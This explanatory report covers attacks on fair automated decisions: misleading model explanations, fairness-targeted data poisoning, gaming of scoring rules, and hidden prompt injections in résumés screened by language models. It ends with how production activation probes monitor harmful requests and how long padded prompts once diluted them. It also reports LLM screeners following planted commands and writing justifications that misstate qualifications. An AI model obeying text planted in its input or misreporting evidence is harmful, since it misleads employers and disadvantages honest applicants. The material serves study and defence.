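A misleading explanation does harm only if somebody believes it. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether law students familiar with bail decisions would believe such explanations. They first asked 47 students which facts about a defendant a bail model should and should not use. The students most wanted the model to ignore race and gender, and to consider previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

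The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted it to use. They showed 41 of the students either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
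|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| An explanation with both pairs of facts | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| An explanation with neither pair | No | No | 70% |
| An explanation with only the wanted facts | No | Yes | 88% |

Each explanation agreed with the model on 97% to 99% of defendants, so fidelity did not distinguish the misleading explanations from the one that disclosed race and gender. An explanation can omit race and remain this accurate if race can largely be inferred from other facts about defendants. The researchers had also warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but this evidently did not deter many of them.

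Only about ten students saw each version, so the 9.1% is probably one person. The difference between 9% and 88% is still far too large to be chance, but the difference between 70% and 88% could be chance. The students judged from one document, while a regulator would have more time and could ask for more evidence.

Lakkaraju and Bastani let the other six students question the model through an interactive tool, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result suggests that readers judge a model better when they can choose the questions. The researchers ran the tool and had no reason to falsify its answers, but a dishonest company could falsify them, as it could in a black-box audit.

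## Experiments that attack fairness through data and inputs

An attacker who corrupts a model's training data can create a fairness gap without the deployer's knowledge, whereas a misleading explanation hides a gap that already exists. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) point out in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* that survey answers are expensive to verify and that crowd workers and websites also supply unreliable data. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) consider an insider in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* who chooses which past cases enter the training data or labels some of them. The evidence on such attacks comes from proofs and experiments on public datasets.

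### Why small groups are the weak point

Suppose Ruth's lender trains a new model to imitate 10,000 past decisions, of which 1,000 concern group B. An attacker changes 100 approvals to refusals, which is 1% of all records.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved before the attack | 4,500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Approved if all 100 changes fall in this group | 4,400 (48.9%) | 200 (20%) |

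The changes would hardly matter in group A, but in group B they affect a tenth of the records and cut the impact ratio from 0.6 to 0.4. The lender would probably not notice this from overall accuracy, because a model that copied every false refusal would be wrong about only 1% more applicants.

The attacker does not even need to choose which records to corrupt. Suppose it gains control of a random 1% and replaces them with invented applicants who all claim to belong to group B. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, prove that this can shift the apparent approval rate of any fixed rule in a group by at most

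α / ((1 − α) r + α)

where α is the corrupted share of all records and r is the group's share of the population. With α at 1%, the limit is 9.2 percentage points for a group that makes up 10% of applicants and 1.1 points for one that makes up 90%.

### What no training method can guarantee

A lender might hope that a better training method would see through the false records. Konstantinov and Lampert prove that no method can do so in every case. Their attacker controls a random share α of the records and knows the training method, the true population and all the other records. For any method, there is some learning problem on which the attacker has at least an even chance of adding this much to the gap in approval rates:

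α / (2 P₀ P₁ (1 − α))

up to a maximum of 1, where P₀ and P₁ are the two groups' shares of the population. The model also becomes less accurate. In a variant of the attack, the model stays as accurate as any the lender could have chosen, and the extra gap is α / (2 P₀). The table applies both formulas.

| Smaller group's share | 1% corrupted | 1% corrupted, accuracy unharmed | 5% corrupted | 5% corrupted, accuracy unharmed |
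|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 points | 1.0 | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 5.6 points | 5.0 | 29.2 | 25.0 |
| 2% | 25.8 points | 25.0 | 100 | 100 |

The proof relies on two situations that the attacker can make indistinguishable. Suppose a few applicants are recent graduates or seasonal workers. In one situation, the graduates belong to group B and repay, while the seasonal workers belong to group A and default. In the other, the roles are reversed. The lender must choose between a rule that approves the graduates and one that approves the seasonal workers. The attacker adds enough records from the false situation to match the true ones, so both situations produce the same data. Any method will choose the wrong rule at least half the time in one of them, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

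This example is contrived. The lender has only two rules to choose from, and with 1% corruption and a group of 10%, even the right rule has a gap of about 94 points, which the attacker widens to 100. The theorem therefore rules out a universal guarantee, but it does not mean that a typical lender would lose 5.6 points. Konstantinov and Lampert show that, given enough data, two natural training methods limit the damage to about the same order of magnitude on any problem.

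### What randomised decisions can save

Blum and colleagues get better results by letting the lender randomise. The lender follows its rule for most applicants, but for a small share it ignores the rule and approves with a fixed probability. A lender limited to two rigid rules may have to abandon the better one because false records make it look unfair. A few random decisions can correct that apparent gap, so the lender can keep the better rule.

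How much accuracy the attacker can still destroy depends on the fairness measure:

| Requirement | Accuracy lost when a share α of the data is corrupt |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | At most proportional to α |
| Calibration in each group | At most proportional to α, if the lender can redraw its score bands after the attack |
| Equal opportunity (equal approval rates among people who would repay) | Proportional to √α in the worst case |
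| Equalized odds | Can be large however small α is |
| Predictive parity (equal repayment rates among people approved) | Can be large however small α is |

Under demographic parity, corrupted data reduces a lender's accuracy here by at most a constant factor more than it would with no fairness requirement. Equal opportunity is harder to protect. Ignoring constant factors, 1% corruption can reduce accuracy by about 10%, because the loss can grow with the square root of the corruption rate, and √0.01 is 0.1. Suppose the lender approves 95% of the people in each group who would repay. With a few false records, the attacker can make group B's rate look like 100%. The lender can't tell which records are false, so the way to restore equality with the least loss of accuracy may be to approve more people in group A, including some who will default.

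The large losses arise when the smaller group is tiny. If group B makes up 1% of applicants and the attacker controls 1% of the records, the attacker can copy every genuine group B record and reverse the outcome in the copy. Whichever group B applicants the lender approves, half will then appear to default. To satisfy predictive parity, the lender would have to accept an equally bad repayment rate in group A.

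These results protect accuracy more than fairness. The lender enforces equal rates on the corrupted data, so the real rates may still differ. In the earlier example, distorting group B's records alone could create a gap of up to 9.2 points. The proofs also show that a good randomised rule exists, but they don't give a practical way to find it from a limited number of records. Randomising makes decisions harder to explain too, because a lender that refused Ruth on a random draw would have to give chance as a reason.

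### Poisoning experiments

*Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) describes an attack that uses false training records to lower the impact ratio. On COMPAS, the attack widened the gap between groups but affected accuracy less. An ordinary poisoning attack, which aims only to cause errors, did far less damage to fairness. The attack also worked when the attacker had no access to the model and used a substitute to design the false records. Its effect became erratic once false records exceeded about 20%, and accuracy sometimes fell enough to reveal the attack. Decision trees and random forests were less affected than other models.

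Chang and colleagues tested whether a fairness requirement makes a model easier to poison. Their weaker attacker could add only genuine records with their true labels. The table shows the results on COMPAS when the attacker added one record for every ten clean ones. Equalized odds compares two error rates between groups, and the gap is the larger of the two differences, measured on people not in the training data.

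| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 0.21 | 0.26 | 93.7% | 87.6% |
| Training gap limited to 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| No training gap allowed | 0.07 | 0.53 | 87.4% | 71.6% |

After the attack, the models with a fairness requirement were less fair than the model without one. The attacker put most of its records in the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the less common outcome. The clean data contained only about 150 of them, and the attacker added about 210 records in total. These additions had little effect on an ordinary model, but a model that had to equalise error rates gave the subgroup extra weight and so learned from the records the attacker had chosen. Adding the same number of randomly chosen records raised the gap in the middle row to only 0.11.

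The size of these effects depends on an unusual dataset. Chang and colleagues removed the 40% of COMPAS records that were hardest to predict, so accuracy starts near 94% instead of about 67%. They then let the attacker use the removed records. On Adult Income, where they removed only 10%, the same type of attack reduced the accuracy of the model with a 0.01 limit by about two points.

A later attack produced larger gaps but made the models less accurate. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, prove that with enough false records an attacker can make naive Bayes, a simple type of model, decide by group alone. In experiments with one false record for every clean one, they increased the gap in favourable predictions between men and women by 77 points for a logistic regression model on COMPAS, while accuracy fell by 28 points. Across three datasets and four types of model, accuracy fell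 by 4 to 42 points. These results don't support the paper's description of the attack as one that needs a small fraction of the data and preserves performance. A lender would notice that half its training data was new and that the model had become less accurate.

Attacks on narrower groups can be harder to detect. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) reports an attack on the Adult Income dataset that reduced a model's accuracy from 91.4% to 76.7% for Black women whose education ended with high school. An audit that compared only men with women, or only Black with White people, could miss much of this damage.

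Most of these attacks date from 2020, and their percentages do not predict what would happen to a lender with millions of records.

### Checking against trusted records

Training methods that tolerate false records have had limited success. In a test on synthetic data, *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) found that adjusting the training data recovered some accuracy, with similar fairness, after an attacker flipped 10% of one group's labels. The paper calls this result preliminary.

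A lender can also keep some records out of the attacker's reach. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned models looked fair on the training data but not on clean data, so a clean test set would have exposed them. Ruth's lender could ask experienced staff to reassess 200 randomly chosen group B applications and compare their approval rate with the model's. With 200 cases, the estimate of the staff's rate would usually be within about six percentage points of the true figure, which is close enough to reveal a fall from 30% to 20% but not one from 30% to 28%.

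This check is affordable and limits how large a gap an attacker can create unnoticed. But it requires the lender to know who belongs to group B, and many US lenders do not. Konstantinov and Lampert warn that bias could go unnoticed for a long time in such cases. The check also doesn't stop a dishonest lender from poisoning its own data or altering its answers to an audit.

### Whether hardening a model harms fairness

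An attacker who can't reach the training data may still alter the inputs to a finished model. The usual defence is adversarial training, which generates altered inputs during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. In 2021 Xu and colleagues reported that this training can leave image classifiers less accurate and less protected on some classes of picture than on others. These classes are not groups of people, so the result does not by itself show discrimination.

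An attacker can also find it easier to change decisions about one group than another. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) calls this robustness bias and measures it by how far each group's members are from the point where the decision changes. Suppose Ruth's lender approves the same share of both groups, but successful applicants score about 75 in group A and about 62 in group B. If the pass mark is 60, an alteration that takes five points off each score would reverse many approvals in group B and few in group A.

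In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) measured how hardening affects groups of people. They trained models on Adult Income to predict who earns more than $50,000, without using sex as an input. The attack altered six numerical entries, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Rivas and Frank also trained hardened models with a "fairness budget", a limit on the squared difference between the average probabilities predicted for men and women. A budget of 0.015 allows a difference of about 12 percentage points (√0.015 ≈ 0.12). The table gives the logistic regression results, averaged over three runs.

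| Training | Gap in favourable predictions | Gap under attack | Balanced accuracy under attack | Men's true-positive rate minus women's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.0 points | 23.9 points | 64.1% | +12.2 points |
| Hardened | 18.5 points | 19.2 points | 71.9% | +17.3 points |
| Hardened, budget of 0.015 | 9.1 points | 9.2 points | 67.3% | −3.0 points |

Balanced accuracy averages the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else. The true-positive rate, shown here without an attack, is the share of actual high earners the model identifies.

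Hardening stopped the attack from widening the gap in favourable predictions but hardly changed the existing gap, and it seemed to increase the difference in true-positive rates. An earlier paper that Rivas co-wrote also found that adversarial training worsened a measure based on equalized odds on Adult Income. Hardening that looks harmless when measured by demographic parity can therefore look harmful when measured by equal opportunity. Three runs are too few to be sure, and the difference in true-positive rates barely increased for a small neural network.

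The budget halved the gap in favourable predictions but reversed the gap in true-positive rates. Compared with hardening alone, men's true-positive rate fell by 15.8 points and women's rose by 4.5, so men's rate went from 17.3 points above women's to 3.0 points below. Most of the progress towards parity came from giving men fewer favourable predictions. With the tightest budget, 0.005, the gap in favourable predictions under attack almost disappeared, but high-earning women were 19.9 points more likely than high-earning men to be identified correctly. Balanced accuracy fell to 59.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

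Rivas and Frank didn't test a fairness budget without hardening, so their experiment cannot show whether hardening worsened the tradeoffs required for parity. Their attacker tried to cause errors rather than widen the fairness gap. An attacker that targeted the gap might do more damage, and these results do not show that the hardened models would withstand it.

### Fairness fixes on slightly different data

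A fairness fix can fail without an attacker if the data change. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, tested eight common practices on six datasets. For each dataset they estimated which characteristics influence which others. The data often left the direction of influence open, as with gender and occupation in Adult Income. They generated artificial datasets from the different possibilities and searched for two similar ones on which the same practice had opposite effects.

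For two well-known methods of adjusting a finished model's decisions, the researchers usually found a pair of artificial datasets on which the method improved fairness in one and worsened it in the other. They found no such pair in five of 15 combinations of dataset and model when the method set different thresholds for each group, and in two of 15 when it balanced calibration against equal error rates. With logistic regression on Adult Income, group thresholds reduced the difference in true-positive rates by 10 points on one artificial dataset and increased it by 27 on another. Removing the sensitive characteristic, such as sex, also helped in some cases and did harm in others.

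The researchers searched for contradictions, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary use. The artificial data are also based on simple statistical models that assume no hidden common causes. The effects varied much less when the team tested the selection of inputs on the original datasets alone. The results still suggest that a deployer should repeat its fairness tests whenever its applicant pool changes. Amsterdam's reweighted model failed in a similar way in its live pilot.

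### What a bias benchmark certifies for a language model

A language model accepts any wording, so an attacker has far more inputs to choose from than the six numbers in Rivas and Frank's experiment. A bias benchmark measures how often a model gives prejudiced answers to a fixed list of questions. The score applies to that version of the model and to similar questions, but an attacker can keep rewording a question until the model gives a prejudiced answer.

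Suppose one wording in 1,000 draws out a biased answer. A benchmark of 1,000 randomly chosen wordings would include no such wording 37% of the time, and the model would get a perfect score. An attacker who tried 5,000 random wordings would find at least one 99% of the time. Real attackers learn from each attempt, so they would usually need fewer. This arithmetic doesn't show how easily an attacker can get biased answers from a particular model. Testers have to measure that for each version, with attacks adapted to its safeguards.

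The harm also depends on who controls the wording. A user who provokes a chatbot into a prejudiced answer has not changed anyone's loan decision. If Ruth's lender uses the model to summarise bank statements, the lender writes the instructions and applicants supply the documents, which may contain planted text. A general benchmark tests neither those instructions nor those documents. The lender would learn more by testing the model on pairs of bank statements that differ only in signs of the applicant's group, using several wordings of its own instructions, and comparing the resulting loan decisions.

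## Field evidence of people gaming the systems that judge them

In the laboratory experiments on explanations and training data, researchers acted as the attackers, while field studies observe real people who gain from a better score. The theory of strategic behaviour predicts that such people will change whatever a known rule rewards, and that some will find this easier than others. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested both predictions on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi.

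### A field trial with phone users in Kenya

Many Kenyans borrow through apps that decide on loans by analysing how people use their phones. The researchers built a similar app, which recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, but not their content. Because financial regulations prevented them from lending money, they paid people whose phone use made them look like a particular type of person, such as a high earner. Participants had answered questions about themselves when they joined, so the researchers could check the app's predictions. Sending fewer texts does not make anyone richer, so any change the payments caused was gaming, not improvement.

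Each week, the researchers randomly assigned each participant either no task or payment for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. Each extra US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts that week. An extra cent for each weekend call with someone outside their contacts led to only 1.2 more calls. Random assignment means that the payments caused these differences.

To turn such responses into a cost, Björkegren and colleagues assumed that changing a behaviour by d actions a week costs a person

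½ × c × d²

where c is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. Each further action costs more than the last, so people stop when the next one would cost as much as it pays. If the rule pays b per action, that happens at d = b/c. With money in US cents, c was 0.035 for sent texts and 0.591 for outgoing calls. A payment of one cent per action should therefore produce about 29 extra texts but fewer than two extra calls.

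Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to change their phone use than someone at the 10th, so a lender could not fully offset gaming just by raising its cutoff. People who described their technical skills as advanced had only about a 10% advantage, so most of the variation had other causes. The researchers did not estimate how hard gaming was by sex or ethnic group.

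### A rule that expects gaming

A standard scoring rule looks for the weights that best fit people's ordinary behaviour. The robust rule looks for the weights that will fit best after people have responded to them. With a single behaviour, it minimises the average of

(y − a − b(x + b/c))²

where y is the correct payment for a person, x is their ordinary behaviour and a is a fixed amount. The standard rule leaves out b/c, the expected gaming. These were the two rules for guessing who earned a high income:

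| | Standard rule, cents per action | Robust rule, cents per action | Cost parameter c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | +0.625 | +0.542 | 0.591 |
| Outgoing texts | −0.395 | −0.107 | 0.035 |
| Incoming texts | +0.065 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Evening texts | 0 | −0.121 | 0.058 |

High earners sent fewer texts, so the standard rule deducted money for texting. But people can easily text less, and the robust rule cut the weight on texts by almost three-quarters. It barely changed the weight on calls, which are harder to fake.

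In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified them as, for example, a high earner. Some knew only the goal, while others also saw the formula and could move sliders to see how much different behaviour would pay. The first group made about seven fewer calls and sent 14 more texts, the opposite of what the formula rewarded. The second group made 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. All four changes were small enough to be due to chance, so the weeks when participants were paid for one behaviour are better evidence that people respond to incentives.

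The table shows the typical error in the payments, combining the tasks on income, intelligence and phone activity.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Formula disclosed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Disclosure raised the error of the standard rule, which ignores gaming, by 23%. When both rules were public, the robust rule's error was 13% lower than the standard rule's. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that replacing a secret standard rule with a public robust one lowers accuracy by about 8%. But the robust rule was also more accurate when both were secret, and compared with the secret robust rule, the loss is 13%. Both are much smaller than the loss from disclosing the standard rule.

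The trial differed from real lending in important ways. Even before any gaming, a model with three inputs explained less than 2% of the variation in income, and its errors were about as large as the average payment. People would also probably try harder to get a loan than they did in the trial, where ten extra calls earned about five cents under the disclosed robust rule. The trial shows that payments cause gaming and suggests that a rule can anticipate some of it, but it doesn't show how much a real lender would lose by publishing its rule.

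Few lenders could run an experiment like this to measure costs. The online appendix to a later version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), examines whether hypothetical survey questions could replace it. The survey overstated the cost of changing the number of texts sent about a hundredfold. Even so, in the researchers' model, a robust rule based on the survey would achieve about four-fifths of the improvement for income, though none for intelligence. Nobody has tried these survey-based rules on participants.

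### Colombia's poverty score

People gamed scores long before AI, and officials sometimes did it for them. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) studies a poverty score, based on household interviews, that Colombia used to decide who qualified for welfare programmes. Some local politicians at first exploited the score by timing the interviews around elections.

The national government then released the formula to local officials. Around the same time, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores, exactly at the eligibility threshold. Real poverty would not be expected to jump at an administrative cutoff, so the break is strong evidence of manipulation, although it cannot identify which households had false scores. In an earlier working paper, Camacho and Conover describe officials directly lowering some households' scores. The break was larger where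 mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were buying support. Björkegren and colleagues put the amount involved at 7% of the national health and social security budget.

This case complicates the idea of keeping a rule from applicants but showing it to trusted insiders, because Colombia's local officials could alter the scores and could gain votes by doing so. According to Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights organisation, the government later changed the algorithm to include a prediction of how much people could earn. It also began checking their answers against 34 public and private databases, which makes false answers harder to sustain.

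### Hidden text in real résumés

Job applicants can try to influence screening software with text that a computer can read but a person cannot see, such as white words on a white page. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched for such text in 196,682 real résumés held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs (July 2024 to November 2025), and 113,405 came from several employers' applicant-tracking systems (July 2019 to December 2025).

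The team built two detectors, ran both on 62,029 résumés and checked samples by hand. The rule-based detector searches for tiny, camouflaged or invisible text, then uses a language model to judge whether each suspicious passage is a deliberate attempt to influence screening. The image-based detector uses a model to compare pictures of the pages with the extracted text and identify what is missing from the pictures.

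| Flagged by | Résumés | Hidden manipulation confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 of 100 checked |
| Rule-based detector only | 276 | 60 of 100 checked |
| Image-based detector only | 85 | 41 of 85 checked |
| Neither | 61,151 | 0 of 100 checked |

From these checks, Zhang and colleagues estimate that 86% of the rule-based detector's flags are correct, and 93% of the image-based detector's. They used the rule-based detector for the full count because it cost 0.01 cents per résumé, compared with 1.3 cents for the image-based one. It flagged 2,030 résumés in total, with a rate of 1.19% among résumés from the matching product and 0.91% among those from the tracking systems.

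The researchers call their figure of roughly 1% a conservative lower bound, but it includes false alarms. If 14% of the flags are wrong, the confirmed share falls to about 0.9%. The true share could also be much higher. A check of 100 unflagged résumés found no missed cases, but up to about 3% of all unflagged résumés could still be missed cases, which would put the total near 4%. The study is still far better evidence of how common the practice is than the earlier anecdotes.

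More than 90% of the hidden text was keywords and other professional details, most often lists of skills, rather than instructions to a language model. Some of it dates from 2019, when applicants were presumably targeting ordinary keyword searches. Reviewers judged whether the text was hidden and intended to influence screening, not whether the applicant had the skills. Two general-purpose detectors caught only 5% and 7% of the manipulated résumés, because a hidden list of skills reads like any other. A third caught 87%, but less than 1% of its flags were correct.

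The share of affected résumés in the tracking systems stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The paper's abstract mentions a noticeable increase over the past one to two years but not the recent decline. In the matching product, the estimated number of affected résumés kept growing because more people applied. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the peak and fear of detection caused the fall, but they did not test either explanation.

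### Who might be wrongly flagged

The rule-based detector's false alarms typically came from decorative text in the background colour, fragments of watermarks left by file converters, and unusual headers or footers. The image-based detector sometimes flagged visible text as hidden, especially in long résumés. A decorative template or a file converter could therefore get an honest applicant flagged. If an employer rejected everyone the rule-based detector flagged, about one in seven of those people would have done nothing wrong, or roughly 280 people across the whole hireEZ collection.

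An employer could reduce this risk by running the image-based detector only on résumés that the rule-based one has flagged, and acting only on those that both flag. The reviewers checked 100 résumés flagged by both detectors, and all of them had been manipulated. For 10,000 résumés, the two checks would cost less than $3 in total and would still catch about three-quarters of the manipulation that the rule-based detector finds.

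In the matching product, the detector flagged some groups of applicants more often than others. It flagged 1.26% of applicants with master's degrees and 1.07% of those with bachelor's degrees. People with doctorates had the lowest rate by education, about 0.6%, but this figure rests on only seven résumés. By region, the rate was 1.29% in Asia, 1.23% in Europe and 1.01% in North America. By job level, applicants in entry-level and executive jobs had above-average rates, and managers had the lowest.

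These differences do not establish that one group cheats more, because Zhang and colleagues did not report how often the detector was wrong for each group, and groups may use different templates or conversion tools. The analysis did not cover race or sex, so it cannot show whether rejecting flagged applicants would lower anyone's impact ratio. Zhang and colleagues warn employers against using the group figures to prejudge applicants.

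### Whether hidden text works

Like the pymetrics records, the hireEZ data contain no hiring decisions, so they show how common hidden text is but not whether it got anyone an interview. To protect applicants, the researchers avoided testing hidden text on live screening systems. Evidence on its effects comes from controlled studies with language models.

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, paired real job advertisements with LinkedIn profiles and asked models to rate each match as strong, potential or none. They added hidden text and counted how often the rating rose. In ten of the twelve model settings tested, hidden keywords raised the rating in only 7% to 23% of cases. In the other two, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning, they raised it in 82% and 94%. Hidden text that pretended the employer had relaxed its requirements was more effective, raising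 the rating in 33% to over 99% of cases.

So the most common trick in real résumés was usually the weakest in the experiment. Applicants may still have a good reason to prefer it, because many screening systems, according to Zhang and colleagues, extract skills and filter by keyword before a language model evaluates the résumé. Mu and colleagues did not test such filters.

Mu and colleagues also asked three people with hiring experience to judge 61 pairs. All three agreed that the candidate was unsuitable in 19 of them. The models accepted 5.3% of these candidates without hidden text and 42.2% with it, averaged over all the attacks. The sample is small, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

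In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), two models ranked ten invented applicants for an IT support job. When all ten were equally experienced and only one added a sentence praising the candidate, that applicant rose 4.2 places on average with DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 0.6 with GPT-4o-mini. A direct command to rank the candidate first gained 4.1 places with DeepSeek and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini. The gains shrank as more applicants used the same text, and with DeepSeek they almost disappeared once about eight in ten did so.

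In a second pool of ten applicants, half had ten years' experience and half had five. The researchers conclude that differences in quality limit manipulation on average, and that weaker candidates only occasionally overtake stronger ones. More worryingly, less experienced applicants who used a command to DeepSeek rose 6.5 places on average. If the model normally ranked the five more experienced applicants first, the others would have an average rank of 8, and a rise of 6.5 would take one of them close to the top.

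Newer models differ in how well they resist instructions embedded in résumés. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on invented résumés containing such instructions. Without protection, three of the four often followed them. The researchers then warned the models to treat résumé text only as evidence, and replaced its spaces with a marker to distinguish it from the employer's instructions. Together, these measures greatly reduced the problem in MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The warning alone was enough for GPT-OSS-120B, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following the embedded instructions even with the marked text. The paper's headline figure, a fall from about 96% to below 6%, therefore does not hold for every model.

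The models' stated reasons offered little protection. Roy and colleagues studied how models responded to instructions to change their decisions, either hidden in a résumé or given by an internal user. In all 93 cases where the decision reversed, the model's justification had a new problem. In one case, the model recorded a missing qualification as met and wrote an explanation to match. Some inconsistency is inevitable when the decision changes and the evidence doesn't. But a recruiter who read only the explanation could mistake the manipulated decision for a well-supported one.

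### The cost to honest applicants

The collapse in gains when many people cheat doesn't help applicants who stay honest. If ten equally good people apply, and hidden text always lifts an applicant above everyone who does not use it, the honest applicants rank below all the cheaters, however many people cheat.

| Applicants who hide text | Places each of them gains | Places each honest applicant loses |
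|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

A ranking has a fixed number of places, so one applicant can rise only if others fall. If nine out of ten applicants cheat, each gains almost nothing, but the tenth falls to the bottom. Honest applicants then have to copy the trick to keep their position. At the rate in the hireEZ data, a vacancy with 100 applicants would attract about one person who hides text. That is close to the case where a cheater gains most and each honest applicant loses least, though the loss still matters to whoever just misses the shortlist.

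Defences against cheating can do more harm than the cheating itself. Mu and colleagues told a model to reject anyone who tried to cheat and trained it to notice instructions planted in its input. Together these measures reduced the attacks' average success rate from 42% to 16%, but they also reduced the share of unmanipulated applications that the model accepted from 46.2% to 26.8%. At those rates, if ten of 1,000 applicants hid text, the defences would stop two or three successful attacks and reject about 190 honest people whom the model would otherwise have accepted, though some of them may not have suited the job.

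Training alone was less damaging to honest applicants, with acceptance falling to 35.9%, but it also stopped fewer attacks.

Mu and colleagues also recommend a gentler option, in which employers remove invisible text before the model reads the résumé and keep the original file for later checks. An applicant whose template triggers the filter by mistake then loses only a decoration or a watermark, not the chance of a job. Applicants could still lie in visible text, but a recruiter could read those claims and ask about them at an interview.

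## Interpretability tools on language models in production

When someone manipulated a résumé-screening model, its written justification changed along with its decision, so reading the justification offered little protection. A company that runs its own language model can also examine the activations behind the text. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now do this in live services, using probes to catch adversarial users who want help with something harmful, such as hacking.

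### How a probe works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called activations, usually several thousand of them. A probe turns one of these lists into a score.

Suppose the list has only three numbers: 0.8, −0.2 and 1.5. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight, for example 2, −1 and 0.4, and adds the results: 1.6 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 2.4. It then adds a learned constant, say −1, to get 1.4. The logistic function converts this to a number between 0 and 1, here 0.80. If the threshold is 0.7, the probe flags the text.

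To find the weights, developers run many harmful and harmless requests through the model, record the activations and adjust the weights until the scores separate the two kinds as well as possible. They choose the threshold separately. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also interrupts more innocent users.

Probes add little computation because they reuse activations the model already computes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate monitoring model with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

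### Why long prompts defeated earlier probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they resemble ordinary questions from programmers and security staff. Prompts can also run to about a million tokens, for example when a user pastes in whole code repositories, and the harmful request may be only a sentence.

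The simplest way to combine a probe's scores for individual tokens is to average them. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that score 5 each. If the user adds 900,000 tokens of harmless code that score −1 each, the average falls from 5 to −0.9999, almost the same as for the code alone.

An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens it has learned to treat as relevant, but it still averages over the whole prompt, so a very long text can dilute the signal from a harmful request. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this, but a harmless prompt with 900,000 tokens then gives the probe 900,000 chances of a false alarm.

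Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise design that calculates a weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result. In the example, ten harmful tokens in a row still average 5, however long the prompt is. A run with one stray token that scores 5 and nine that score −1 averages −0.4 if all ten have equal weight.

| How the monitor reads the prompt | Attacks in long prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Reworded attacks missed | Weighted error |
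|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Attention-weighted average of all tokens | 87.9% | 0% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0% | 44.0% | 3.9% | 21.9% |
| Highest ten-token window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The researchers trained the selected probe only on short prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. The researchers made the long attacks by inserting harmful requests into collections of code, and real attacks may look different. The new design helped less with conversations that become harmful over several turns, where it missed 26% of attacks.

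The last column combines the error rates on all the test sets, including some that the table leaves out. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because nearly all users are harmless. A probe can therefore have a weighted error of 2.6% and still miss more than 40% of the reworded attacks.

### Consulting a language model on doubtful cases

A cascade uses a probe to classify the easy prompts and a language model, which is slower and more expensive to run, to classify the rest. The developer sets two thresholds for the probe's score. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if its score is above the higher one. Prompts that score in between go to the language model.

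Google's probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that reads every prompt. A cascade that combined a probe with a model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and consulted the model on about 8% of cases, had a lower error rate than either alone. At that rate, a service with a million prompts a day would send about 80,000 of them to the language model.

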